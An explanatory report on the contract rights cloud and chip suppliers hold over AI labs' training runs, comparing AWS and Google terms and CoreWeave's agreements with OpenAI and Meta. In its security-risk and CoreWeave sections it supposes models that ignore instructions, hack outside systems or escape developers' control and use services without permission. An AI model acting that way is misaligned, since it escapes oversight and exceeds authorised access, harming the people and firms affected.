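# Cloud and chip suppliers' contractual power over AI labs' training runs

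## What do AI labs rent or buy, and what could a supplier withhold?

AI labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that develop large AI models. Many of them own few of the computers they use. They rent capacity from cloud companies, lease chips, or pay another firm to build and run a data center for them. The largest of these contracts are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The contracts also give suppliers rights, such as the right to cut off a customer that breaks the rules or to end the arrangement after a notice period. Because a lab cannot produce a new model without computers, a supplier could in principle use its contract to stop or slow the development of a model it thought dangerous.

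A supplier's power over a lab comes from the contract between them, and the supplier can use it without any government acting first. The extent of that power depends on what the lab is renting, from whom and on what terms.

AI labs rent what the industry calls compute, meaning specialised chips and the power, cooling and networks that make them usable. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

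### Training and inference

A model is a large set of numbers, and a training run is the long computation that sets them. The chips process a batch of text or other data, measure how far the model's predictions missed, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Developers measure a run's size by its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Suppose a run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and one good chip manages 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That chip would need 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years, while 100,000 such chips working together without a pause would need about 116 days.

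The chips in a training run all adjust the same model, so they must combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. Labs therefore want the chips in one building or on one campus, with very fast links between them. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but the links are slower and the engineering is harder. One failed chip can hold up thousands of others, and chips fail often at this scale, so labs regularly save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the run's state, and restart from the latest one after a fault.

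A supplier's leverage depends a good deal on where the lab stores its checkpoints. If the lab has one somewhere the supplier does not control, cutting off the run would destroy little finished work. The lab would mainly lose time, depending on how soon it could find another block of chips of similar size.

Inference is the running of a finished model to answer users' requests. Each request takes seconds or minutes and uses a small share of the hardware, and a lab can send it to any data center with room. If the lab loses one site, this reduces its capacity, but it can easily move the work elsewhere. Training and inference are less distinct than they were, because labs now follow the main training run (pre-training) with further rounds (post-training) in which the model generates many answers, which is inference, and learns from their scores.

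Most of the money spent on compute goes to developing models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.7 billion for developing models and $2.4 billion for serving customers. The $9.7 billion figure looks too high, because Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, put all compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion. Even if the total was $9 billion, serving customers accounted for little more than a quarter of it.

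### From the chip designer to the lab

AI labs are at the end of a supply chain that begins with chip designers. Nvidia is the best known, and AMD is a rival. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Data center owners come next. The largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Some landlords supply only the building and the power.

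A company that sells chips has most of its leverage before delivery, while one that rents them out controls the machines, the building and the network connection for as long as the rental lasts. The company operating the data center therefore usually has the most leverage over a run already under way, though a chip designer has more influence over who can begin the next one.

Few of these companies have only one role in the supply chain. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains its own models and owns shares in Anthropic. It also rents chips from SpaceX. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) described a deal for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $8,400 per chip per month, in data centers that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built and SpaceX now owns. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Oracle will rent out Google's own chips, called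 TPUs, and that OpenAI plans to buy them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini noted.

Scarcity gives all of these suppliers more bargaining power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said current supply is only about 70 percent of demand, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

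### The contracts

A small customer accepts a cloud company's standard terms. A large lab usually negotiates a master services agreement, which sets the general rules, and then places separate orders under it. Each order is typically for reserved capacity, a stated amount of hardware that the supplier keeps for that customer for a fixed period. Cloud contracts also commonly include an acceptable-use policy (AUP), which lists what the customer may not do with the service, though a lab with enough bargaining power may get the terms changed.

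Large orders are often take-or-pay, which means the lab owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon, for example, require it to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But the supplier delivers capacity in blocks over several years, and earns the money only as it hands over each block.

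Press reports often describe such contracts as "non-cancelable", which mostly refers to limits on the customer's right to leave. Anthropic can leave its Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, except for blocks that Microsoft has not delivered. This leaves open when the supplier may stop the service, which is what matters for safety.

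### Who supplies whom

The prospectus Anthropic published on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the fullest public account of one lab's dependence on its suppliers. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion.

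The $389.9 billion total is less firm than "at least" suggests, because it adds three minimums and one maximum: $114.5 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft, and up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, under agreements that either side can end early.

The totals have since risen. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic's first amendment put all its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion and raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion. The amendment of November 10 put the total at $900.9 billion, with about half falling before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this may never be spent, since Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) pointed out that $213.8 billion of the earlier total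 depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or was subject to termination rights that a party could already use.

OpenAI has made no comparable filing, and the published figures measure different things. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a projection of spending up to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a higher projection in a presentation to investors. Both are plans. The closest to a like-for-like count of signed contracts is AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which gives OpenAI $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. AIStockWire is a small outlet, its count includes ceilings as well as minimums, and its Anthropic figure is well below Anthropic's own, so the count is more useful for comparing the two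 labs than for estimating either one's total. 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, reported an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, based on OpenAI's disclosed deals. He calculated that OpenAI would spend $614 billion by 2030 if every deal runs to schedule.

OpenAI also deals with much smaller suppliers and with landlords. It has a contract with TensorWave for AMD chips (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*) and leases a whole data center campus from SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

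Thinking Machines Lab is a smaller lab that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded in 2025. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, partly for training, and that Nvidia had also invested in it. The announcement gave no price. One gigawatt is a sixth of the data center capacity that OpenAI has contracted from Oracle alone. For inference, the lab rents from the cloud company Crusoe, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). Two other young labs, Mirendil and Ineffable Intelligence, chose a hyperscaler, Google, according to Tarre's *Mirendil taps Google Cloud AI hypercomputer for research* (2026) and Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026).

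The table lists the main arrangements as of late 2026. The Broadcom figure comes from a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw and reported on in a story KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The CoreWeave figure comes from CoreWeave (2025).

| Lab | Supplier | What the lab gets | Size and term | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | Cloud capacity | At least $121.3bn, to July 2033 | Sean |
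| Anthropic | Amazon | Cloud capacity | At least $110.0bn, to April 2036 | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Cloud capacity | At least $44.9bn, to June 2033 | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Broadcom | Leased equipment | About $161.2bn | KSL |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Data-center capacity | About $300bn | 杨 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Cloud capacity | About $250bn | 杨 |
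| OpenAI | Amazon | Cloud capacity, partly Trainium | About $138bn over eight years | 鲍 and 张 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Capacity for training and inference | Up to about $22.4bn | CoreWeave |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | AMD chips | 457 megawatts over six years | Dina |
| OpenAI | SB Energy | Leased campus | 10 gigawatts | Deutscher |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Nvidia | Systems for training and other uses | At least 1 gigawatt, from early 2027 | Thinking Machines Lab |
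| Thinking Machines Lab | Crusoe | Inference | $65m a year | ServerNews |
| Google | SpaceX | About 110,000 Nvidia chips | $920m a month, October 2026 to June 2029 | Tech Times |

A supplier's power over a particular training run depends on whose machines the run uses, and labs seldom publish that. The size of a contract is a poor guide. CoreWeave's deals make up about 3 percent of AIStockWire's total for OpenAI, yet CoreWeave announced the latest of them as capacity for training OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models.

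### Five ways to withhold

A supplier can suspend a customer's service, terminate the contract, decline to renew or expand it, delay or reallocate chips, or use rights that come with shares in the lab.

Suspension temporarily stops service while the contract stays in force. Of the five, it is the only one that reliably interrupts a run already under way without delay. Once the operator disables access to the machines, the computation ends within minutes. If the latest checkpoint is on the same supplier's storage, the lab may be unable to retrieve it. If the lab has another copy, it can resume elsewhere, but not necessarily soon. Anthropic has built software that helps it place work on Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but a large run still needs thousands of free chips on one fast network. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's capacity would cost Anthropic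 $3 billion to $5 billion. That estimate predates the prospectus, and the SpaceX arrangement has grown since, so the cost is probably higher now.

Termination ends the contract for good, usually more slowly. If a supplier terminates for cause, meaning that the customer has broken the agreement, the customer generally gets a cure period to fix the breach. Termination for convenience needs notice but no reason. Either side can give 90 days' notice on Anthropic's two SpaceXAI agreements once their initial periods end, in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits are therefore in early April and at the end of May. A training run with two months left would finish within the notice period, but one that had just begun might not. The agreements are still large. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, compared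 with about $34 billion a year for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums combined, by Sean's calculation, which spreads them evenly.

A supplier's refusal to renew or expand a contract would not affect a run that fits within the capacity already under contract. The big cloud agreements last until 2033 or 2036, so a refusal to renew looks remote. A refusal to expand would affect labs much sooner, because they keep outgrowing their capacity. OpenAI signed three successive deals with CoreWeave between March and September 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at prices well above those of its long contracts. A lab whose supplier turned it down could probably still train its next model, but later or at greater cost.

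A supplier can delay capacity that the lab has ordered but not yet received. This doesn't affect the current run, but it holds back the next one by weeks or months, depending on how late the chips are. The supplier isn't paid in the meantime, and Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Late delivery is so common that a deliberate delay would be hard to prove. In late October, for example, Microsoft told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was behind schedule. Reallocation takes effect faster than delay if the supplier takes back chips already in use, because this in effect suspends the run using them. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia chooses which buyers get scarce chips first, which mostly affects runs that have not started.

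Shareholder rights are the slowest to affect a training run. A shareholder may be able to vote, attach conditions to new money or withhold it, but can't use these rights to shut down machines. The suppliers' votes in Anthropic are also weak. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Suppliers are more likely to exert influence through funding. Zinner lists up to $20 billion of further financing from Google, some of which Google can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and up to $15 billion from Amazon, which Anthropic can draw in stages as it reaches milestones for compute capacity. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its share sale, so losing both sources of financing would not have interrupted a run in progress.

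## What do standard cloud terms forbid?

Startups that rent chips from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud usually accept the standard terms by clicking a button. These terms don't specifically forbid training a dangerous model, and most training runs would comply with them even if the finished model could help someone build a weapon. But AWS can suspend a customer it reasonably considers a security risk, and it can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. A supplier can therefore stop a small lab's training run fairly easily, and the exact wording of the terms mostly affects how quickly it can do so.

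Large labs negotiate their own contracts. Google Cloud says its standard terms do not apply to a customer that has signed an offline version for the same account.

The table compares AWS's and Google's default terms. AWS sets out its suspension and termination rights in its Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026) and lists prohibited uses in a short acceptable use policy (AWS, 2021). Google divides its rules similarly. Google's 24-hour period comes from an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

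| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Illegal or fraudulent activity, violating others' rights, encouraging violence or serious harm, child abuse, attacks on computers, spam | A similar list, plus "High Risk Activities" and work under US arms-export rules |
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk to AWS or any third party, harm to its systems, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | AUP violations, threats to its services or other customers, late payment or risk of non-payment |
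| Notice before suspension | None required beyond telling the customer; two business days to remove prohibited content in most cases | 24 hours to fix an AUP violation |
| Who decides | AWS, if its judgment is reasonable | Google |
| Termination for cause | After 30 days to fix the breach, or at once if the customer cannot fix it | The same, since September 2, 2026 |
| Termination for convenience | At least 30 days' notice | A long-standing right in Google's terms |
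| Changes to the terms | Take effect on posting | Material changes usually take effect 30 days after posting |

### Rules written for web hosting

AWS last updated its AUP on July 1, 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's list is also older than most of today's AI business. Its February 2023 version already had the current clauses on illegal activity and violence (Google Cloud, 2023).

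Cloud companies wrote these lists to deal with the problems that websites and mail servers cause. If one customer sends spam, other networks may block the supplier's internet addresses, which hurts the other customers who use them. A company that hosts illegal content can also face legal claims. Google, for example, closes the accounts of repeat copyright infringers to keep its protection from such claims under US law. Outsiders can usually see this kind of abuse, and AWS's AUP ends with instructions for reporting it. A training run sends nothing to anyone outside the lab, so it is unlikely to produce a complaint.

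Suppliers can ban a type of computation outright. The AWS Service Terms (2026) forbid customers to mine cryptocurrency, and Google allows it only with prior written approval. Neither company has to show that the mining hurt anyone. A supplier could write a similar rule for training, such as requiring approval for runs above a certain size, but neither AWS nor Google has one in its standard terms.

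### Illegal and harmful use

Suppose a startup is training a model on biology research. The model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the startup wants to sell it to drug companies and nobody has misused it.

Both suppliers ban illegal activity. The ban covers a startup that knowingly helps a terrorist group, even if the group has not yet hurt anyone. It does not cover the drug-discovery startup unless a law restricts the training itself. Suppliers also apply their rules to planned uses. Amazon told shareholders in its 2022 proxy statement that AWS had turned down customers whose proposed uses would have violated its AUP.

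AWS also bans using its services to "promote, or actively encourage" violence or other serious harm. A biological attack would count as serious harm, but building a model that could help an attacker is different from encouraging an attack. Customers also must not "facilitate or allow others" to break the rules, but that clause concerns other people's use of AWS. An attacker who ran a copy of the startup's AWS-trained model on another company's machines would not be using AWS.

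Google's ban on "High Risk Activities" comes closer to covering dangerous training. Google has long defined these as activities where the use or failure of its services could reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury or damage, and its examples include weaponry. The ban can therefore apply before anyone is harmed. Training a model specifically to design weapons would probably break it. The drug-discovery model is a harder case, because Google would need to argue that death or damage could reasonably be expected, not just that it was remotely possible. Google's other examples include air traffic control and life support, which suggests that it was mainly worried about being held responsible if its servers failed.

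Google also bars work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military goods and technical data. This ban might cover a model trained on controlled missile designs, but almost certainly not one trained on published biology papers. Google seems to have imposed it to avoid a compliance burden, since the company does sell to some customers with defense work. According to the Google Cloud summary of changes, it launched a special configuration in July 2026 for work under Canada's Controlled Goods rules.

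The AUP itself has one clause on weapons, and it applies only to customers of Google Maps Platform, Google's mapping service for software developers, not to customers who rent chips. It forbids assisting in the use of weapons where that use would, or is likely to, violate the law. The archived AUP of February 9, 2026 had no Maps section (Google Cloud, 2026), and Google seems to have moved the section in later from a separate Maps policy.

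Microsoft and Oracle have used similar standard terms. In 2025, Microsoft's banned illegal use, malware, spam and unauthorized access, and restricted uses where a failure of the service could cause death or serious injury. That restriction would not apply to a dangerous model that trained successfully, because the service would not have failed. Under Oracle's standard cloud agreement at that time, customers agreed not to use anything resulting from the service for purposes that export laws prohibit, including the proliferation of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Oracle could have relied on this against a customer working for a weapons program, but it would have had a weaker case against a company whose model was merely capable of helping one.

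### Security risks

Suppose a second startup is training a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In tests, the model sometimes ignores instructions, and its developers cannot reliably stop it.

AWS bans violating the security of any network or computer, including those of other companies. If the model broke into an outside system during training, the startup would be in breach even if nobody had told the model to do this, because AWS customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorized or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. Google's security rules mostly protect Google's own services and equipment. Google does ban distributing viruses and other "destructive" items, which might apply if the startup published a model that writes malware, but would not apply while the model was still in training.

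Until the model attacks something, the startup has broken neither supplier's AUP. But AWS's right to suspend is wider than its list of prohibited uses. It can suspend a customer immediately, on notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use of its services "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". A model that attacks software, disobeys its developers and has access to the internet arguably poses such a risk already. The case is weaker if the startup trains the model on an isolated network, because the danger would then come from what someone did with the finished model. AWS would have to argue that this counts as a risk from the use of its services. The argument is weaker still for the biology model, since "security" in a cloud contract normally means the security of computers and data.

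AWS can also suspend a customer whose use "could subject" AWS, its affiliates or any third party to liability. The word "could" sets a low threshold, so AWS can act before anyone has sued or been injured. If AWS feared a lawsuit over a future attack, it could use this clause to suspend either startup, though it would still need a reasonable basis for thinking that a court might hold someone liable. This is probably AWS's broadest ground for stopping a dangerous run before it causes harm.

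A suspended startup would have little to gain from a dispute. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other damages at what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. The startup must still pay any charges AWS bills during the suspension. If the startup has not fixed the problem within 30 days, AWS can terminate the contract immediately.

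A lab that kept all its checkpoints on AWS could also lose the whole training run if AWS terminated its agreement for cause. AWS normally keeps a departing customer's data for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying its bills, but it does not promise this when it terminates for cause.

Google's right to suspend a customer for security reasons covers threats to its services, its infrastructure and its other customers. It is less useful against a model that mainly endangers people who have nothing to do with Google's cloud.

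### Rules about AI

Both companies have AI-specific terms, but these mostly apply to customers who use the supplier's own AI products. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (AWS, 2025), last updated on January 13, 2025, bans deliberate disinformation, harm to individuals or groups, and the use of its AI services to carry out a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control. The policy covers AI and machine-learning services "that we provide", so it would not normally apply to a lab that rents bare chips and runs its own training software.

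The policy may well cover training runs that use Amazon SageMaker, because SageMaker is a managed machine-learning service that AWS provides. But the prohibitions concern what a customer does with AI, such as tracking people unlawfully or impersonating them, which is different from training a model that could later do these things. AWS can at least ask SageMaker customers about their plans, because the policy requires them to describe their intended uses on request.

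AWS bars customers from using its AI services to generate material for the express purpose of training another AI model, except where the service permits it. The clause seems designed to stop rivals from copying AWS's products, since it doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous models. A lab could train a dangerous model on its own data without breaching the clause, but might breach it by training a harmless model on an Amazon chatbot's answers. Google added a training restriction to its AI terms in August 2023.

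Google's later changes have focused more on how people use finished models. In October 2024 it added a section on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse", which lets it log and review a customer's prompts if its tools detect a possible violation. The latest change, dated October 12, 2026, concerns AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. ConductAtlas reported that customers may no longer use agents for high-risk activities, for unapproved cryptocurrency mining or in breach of the AUP. This change would affect companies that deploy agents on Google Cloud, but it adds little to Google's power over a company that is still training one.

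### Stopping a run without a breach

AWS can end the contract without a breach by giving 30 days' notice. If it gave notice on the first day of a 116-day run, like the earlier example, the lab would lose access with roughly three-quarters of the work still to do. AWS can end the contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so an informal request from an official might be enough.

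The type of capacity a startup has bought also matters. Spot Instances are spare machines that AWS rents out cheaply and can take back when it needs the capacity. Reserved Instances are discounted in return for a longer commitment, and AWS refunds the unused part of any upfront payment if it terminates the agreement without cause. Its Service Terms include no such refund for Capacity Blocks, the reservations it sells for machine learning, and their full price is nonrefundable. A startup that had paid for a block in advance might therefore have to argue with AWS over money as well as look for new chips.

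Google made the most relevant recent change to either company's termination rights. Until September 2, 2026, it had to give a customer in material breach 30 days to fix the problem before terminating for cause. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that Google can now terminate at once if it reasonably decides that the customer cannot fix the breach. Google made this change alongside new rules on unpaid bills and fee avoidance, so AI safety was probably not the reason. The change would still help Google act quickly against a customer whose training run clearly broke the ban on high-risk activities.

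AWS's updates to its Customer Agreement in May and June 2026 were more routine. They included a new address for its Japanese subsidiary and a new contracting company for customers in Mexico, according to AWS's *Customer Agreement What's Changed* (2026). But AWS can change the agreement or the AUP at any time by posting a new version, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. Google's changes to its AUP usually take effect after 30 days. Either company could ban a kind of training that worried it, and the ban could take effect well before a training run of several months had finished.

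## What do large labs' negotiated contracts allow?

Standard cloud terms give a supplier several ways to stop a small customer's training run, but a large lab can negotiate most of them away. OpenAI did so in its May 2025 contract to rent servers from CoreWeave. CoreWeave may not suspend or terminate OpenAI's service because OpenAI violated the acceptable use policy, or even because it used the servers illegally. An older contract with Meta gives CoreWeave more freedom to act.

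CoreWeave filed both contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and blacked out many of the time limits and sums. Most contracts of this kind are secret, so these two are the best public evidence of what a supplier will agree to give up.

### When CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI covers "bare metal" servers, which means that CoreWeave supplies and maintains the machines while OpenAI runs its own software on them. The two chief executives, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed it on May 7 and 8, 2025. Section 2(d) forbids CoreWeave to suspend OpenAI's access "at any time for any reason", apart from the exceptions in the contract. Besides a request from OpenAI itself, these are:

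- a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires the suspension
- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates
- maintenance or another planned outage that both companies have agreed on
- force majeure, meaning an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a war, a pandemic or a power failure
- OpenAI's failure to pay fees it does not dispute, after notice and a grace period (section 11(a))

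None of these exceptions concerns dangerous work, and CoreWeave has no equivalent of AWS's rights to suspend a customer over security risks or possible liability. If a model in training attacked CoreWeave's own network, section 2(d) would not let CoreWeave cut off access for that reason. Section 4(b) lets OpenAI probe CoreWeave's defenses and do malware research on CoreWeave's systems, as long as OpenAI takes reasonable precautions.

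CoreWeave would also struggle to argue that a dangerous model counts as force majeure. The event has to be unforeseeable, and CoreWeave knew it was renting servers to a company that builds some of the world's most capable models. Government restrictions count as force majeure, so the clause might help if a regulator with no authority over CoreWeave banned a training run, but a phone call from a worried official would not be enough.

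If CoreWeave suspends service, it must tell OpenAI immediately, share what it knows about the cause and use its best efforts to resume. If the reason is a law enforcement order, it must also cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests for help challenging the order. CoreWeave earns nothing while the service is down, unless a government order resulted solely from OpenAI's breach of the contract.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the rules

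OpenAI still has to obey the law and follow the AUP. But section 3(a) leaves the AUP out of its list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach of the contract. The omission looks deliberate, because an earlier sentence in the same section includes the AUP among the documents OpenAI must follow.

Section 9(c) removes most of the remaining doubt. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the AUP, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses from a lawsuit), and CoreWeave cannot terminate the contract over that use. Suppose OpenAI violated the AUP while training a model, a criminal used the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sued CoreWeave over the violation. OpenAI would have to defend the case and pay any damages the court awarded against CoreWeave. The contract caps most of each side's liability, but not this indemnity.

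The indemnity protects CoreWeave's finances rather than the public. It applies only once someone makes a claim, when the model has probably already done the damage. It may make CoreWeave less inclined to intervene, because OpenAI would bear most of the cost of any lawsuits. But CoreWeave can't rely on it completely, since OpenAI might be unable to pay after a large enough disaster.

CoreWeave's one possible way around section 9(c) is to allege a different kind of breach, since the section preserves its right to terminate the contract "in accordance with its terms". If a model escaped its developers' control and started using parts of the service without permission, CoreWeave could argue that OpenAI had breached section 4(b), which requires it to take reasonable precautions against unauthorized use. OpenAI would reply that CoreWeave's real complaint was about prohibited use, for which it can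 only claim an indemnity. CoreWeave would have a reasonable case if the model had damaged its systems, but a much weaker one if the model was merely capable of helping someone build a weapon.

A court might also refuse to enforce section 9(c) if enforcement would make CoreWeave help with a serious crime. But CoreWeave would need good evidence of the crime, and section 4(a) bars it from looking at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it to.

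### Ending the OpenAI contract

Under section 10(b), CoreWeave can terminate if OpenAI commits a material breach and does not fix it within the cure period, or if OpenAI enters bankruptcy proceedings. CoreWeave redacted the length of the cure period. Except for unpaid bills, OpenAI can get an extension if it has started to fix the problem, is using its best efforts and can finish within a further limit, which is also redacted. Nothing in the published text lets CoreWeave terminate for convenience.

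Section 10(e) requires CoreWeave to keep the servers running for a "Termination Period" after either side ends the contract, while OpenAI keeps paying. CoreWeave has to give at least two weeks' notice of the date when this period will end. The minimum length is redacted, and only OpenAI can ask for a shorter period. If the contract ended because of unpaid bills, CoreWeave has to continue service only on a condition that it also redacted.

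This arrangement gives OpenAI time to move its work, but it could also let a training run finish. If the cure period were 30 days and the Termination Period 60, a run that started on the day CoreWeave gave notice would have 90 days. The 116-day run in the earlier example would be about three-quarters complete by then. If both periods were 60 days, it would finish four days before the Termination Period ended.

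### Meta's contract

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, is closer to ordinary cloud terms. The table shows the main differences.

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for security reasons | No right to suspend | At CoreWeave's sole discretion, to protect its own systems or its providers' |
| Suspension at a government's request | A law enforcement or court order that expressly requires it, or a binding demand from CoreWeave's own regulator | Any government demand or law enforcement request that requires it |
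| AUP violation | Indemnity only | A breach of contract |
| Termination for cause | Uncured material breach, but not for unlawful use or an AUP violation | Any uncured material breach |
| Service after termination | Continues for a redacted period | No promise to continue |
| Payment if CoreWeave terminates | Redacted | All remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity |
| If documents conflict | Exhibits override the main text | The main text overrides exhibits |

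CoreWeave has "sole discretion" to suspend service to Meta, but only for emergency maintenance, for security or to comply with a government demand. The security clause covers CoreWeave's network and hardware and those of its providers. CoreWeave could therefore use it to suspend Meta immediately if a model in training were trying to break into other parts of the data center, but not if a model had learned to design biological viruses and posed no threat to computers.

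CoreWeave could terminate the contract over more kinds of danger, but termination takes longer. Section 3(a) makes any violation of the acceptable use policy a breach, while section 11(b) allows termination only for a material breach that Meta fails to fix in time. Section 3(c) also bans Meta from uploading or transmitting anything "unlawful, injurious" or containing malicious code. CoreWeave might argue that a model able to help with a biological attack is injurious. But the contract does not define the word, and because it appears alongside things like malware, it more naturally means material that does harm directly.

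If CoreWeave terminated for a valid reason, section 11(c) would protect much of its income. For example, if Meta had $1 billion of fees left to pay and CoreWeave rented the same machines to someone else for $700 million, Meta would still owe $300 million. Chips are scarce enough that CoreWeave could probably find another customer. It might still hesitate to terminate, because it borrows against its customers' contracts and depends on their payments to repay the loans.

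OpenAI got better terms than Meta, though Meta is a much larger company. A likely reason is that OpenAI depends more heavily on rented servers and bargained harder over the risk of losing them. Its contract seems to be a heavily edited standard form, since two sections contain only the words "intentionally omitted". CoreWeave also has fewer ways out of the OpenAI contract over small matters. If someone claims that its service infringes a patent, for instance, CoreWeave can end the affected Meta order on 30 days' notice, but for OpenAI it has to change the service or get a license to keep providing it.

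### The missing acceptable-use policies

Each contract includes CoreWeave's AUP as an exhibit, but the filed copies list the exhibits' titles without reproducing the policy. The filings therefore don't show whether CoreWeave restricts any kind of AI training.

The missing text matters most for Meta, because CoreWeave could end Meta's contract over a serious violation of the acceptable use policy (AUP). The contract defines the AUP as the policy on CoreWeave's website and attaches "a current version". CoreWeave could argue that this lets it add a rule on dangerous training by updating the web page, as AWS can under its standard terms. Meta would probably answer that it agreed only to the attached version. OpenAI's contract avoids this dispute by defining the AUP as the attached text alone.

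Exhibits to OpenAI's contract override the main text if the two conflict, so a right to suspend service in the AUP might prevail over the ban in section 2(d). CoreWeave would have difficulty using such a right, however, because section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and the contract defines "Agreement" to include its exhibits. The indemnity would therefore probably remain CoreWeave's only remedy for an AUP violation, even if the AUP provides others.

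### A worked example

Suppose an employee of the customer tells CoreWeave that a model in training can now give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the customer's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds to them, this is a danger threshold that requires it to pause training until it has stronger safeguards. The customer has not paused, and the run has 100 days left. It has paid its bills, and no court or regulator has acted.

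The table shows what CoreWeave may do under each contract and when, counting from the day it hears from the whistleblower. It assumes a 30-day cure period, since the real periods are redacted.

| | Customer is OpenAI | Customer is Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Ask for an explanation, urge a pause and refuse new orders; no right to suspend | The same, and send notice of a material breach if it has grounds |
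| Day 30 | No new rights | Prepare to terminate when the cure period ends, if Meta has not fixed a material breach |
| Day 90 | No new rights, with ten days of training left | If it terminated on day 31, the run has been off its servers for about two months, and CoreWeave can rent them to someone else |

CoreWeave's hardest task under the Meta contract would be to show that Meta had breached it. Neither Meta's contract nor OpenAI's mentions the customer's safety policy, which is a promise to the public rather than to CoreWeave. Breaking that promise would matter if CoreWeave's acceptable use policy or a law required customers to follow their own policies. If a law did, Meta's failure to pause training could count as illegal use of the service and therefore as a breach. OpenAI's failure to pause would also be illegal use, but CoreWeave's only remedy would be the indemnity.

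Meta could also keep the contract by fixing the breach. It might pause the run, add the safeguards and resume, which would be good for safety. Or it could deny the breach and keep training while the two companies argued. If CoreWeave terminated the contract and a court later sided with Meta, CoreWeave would itself have broken the contract.

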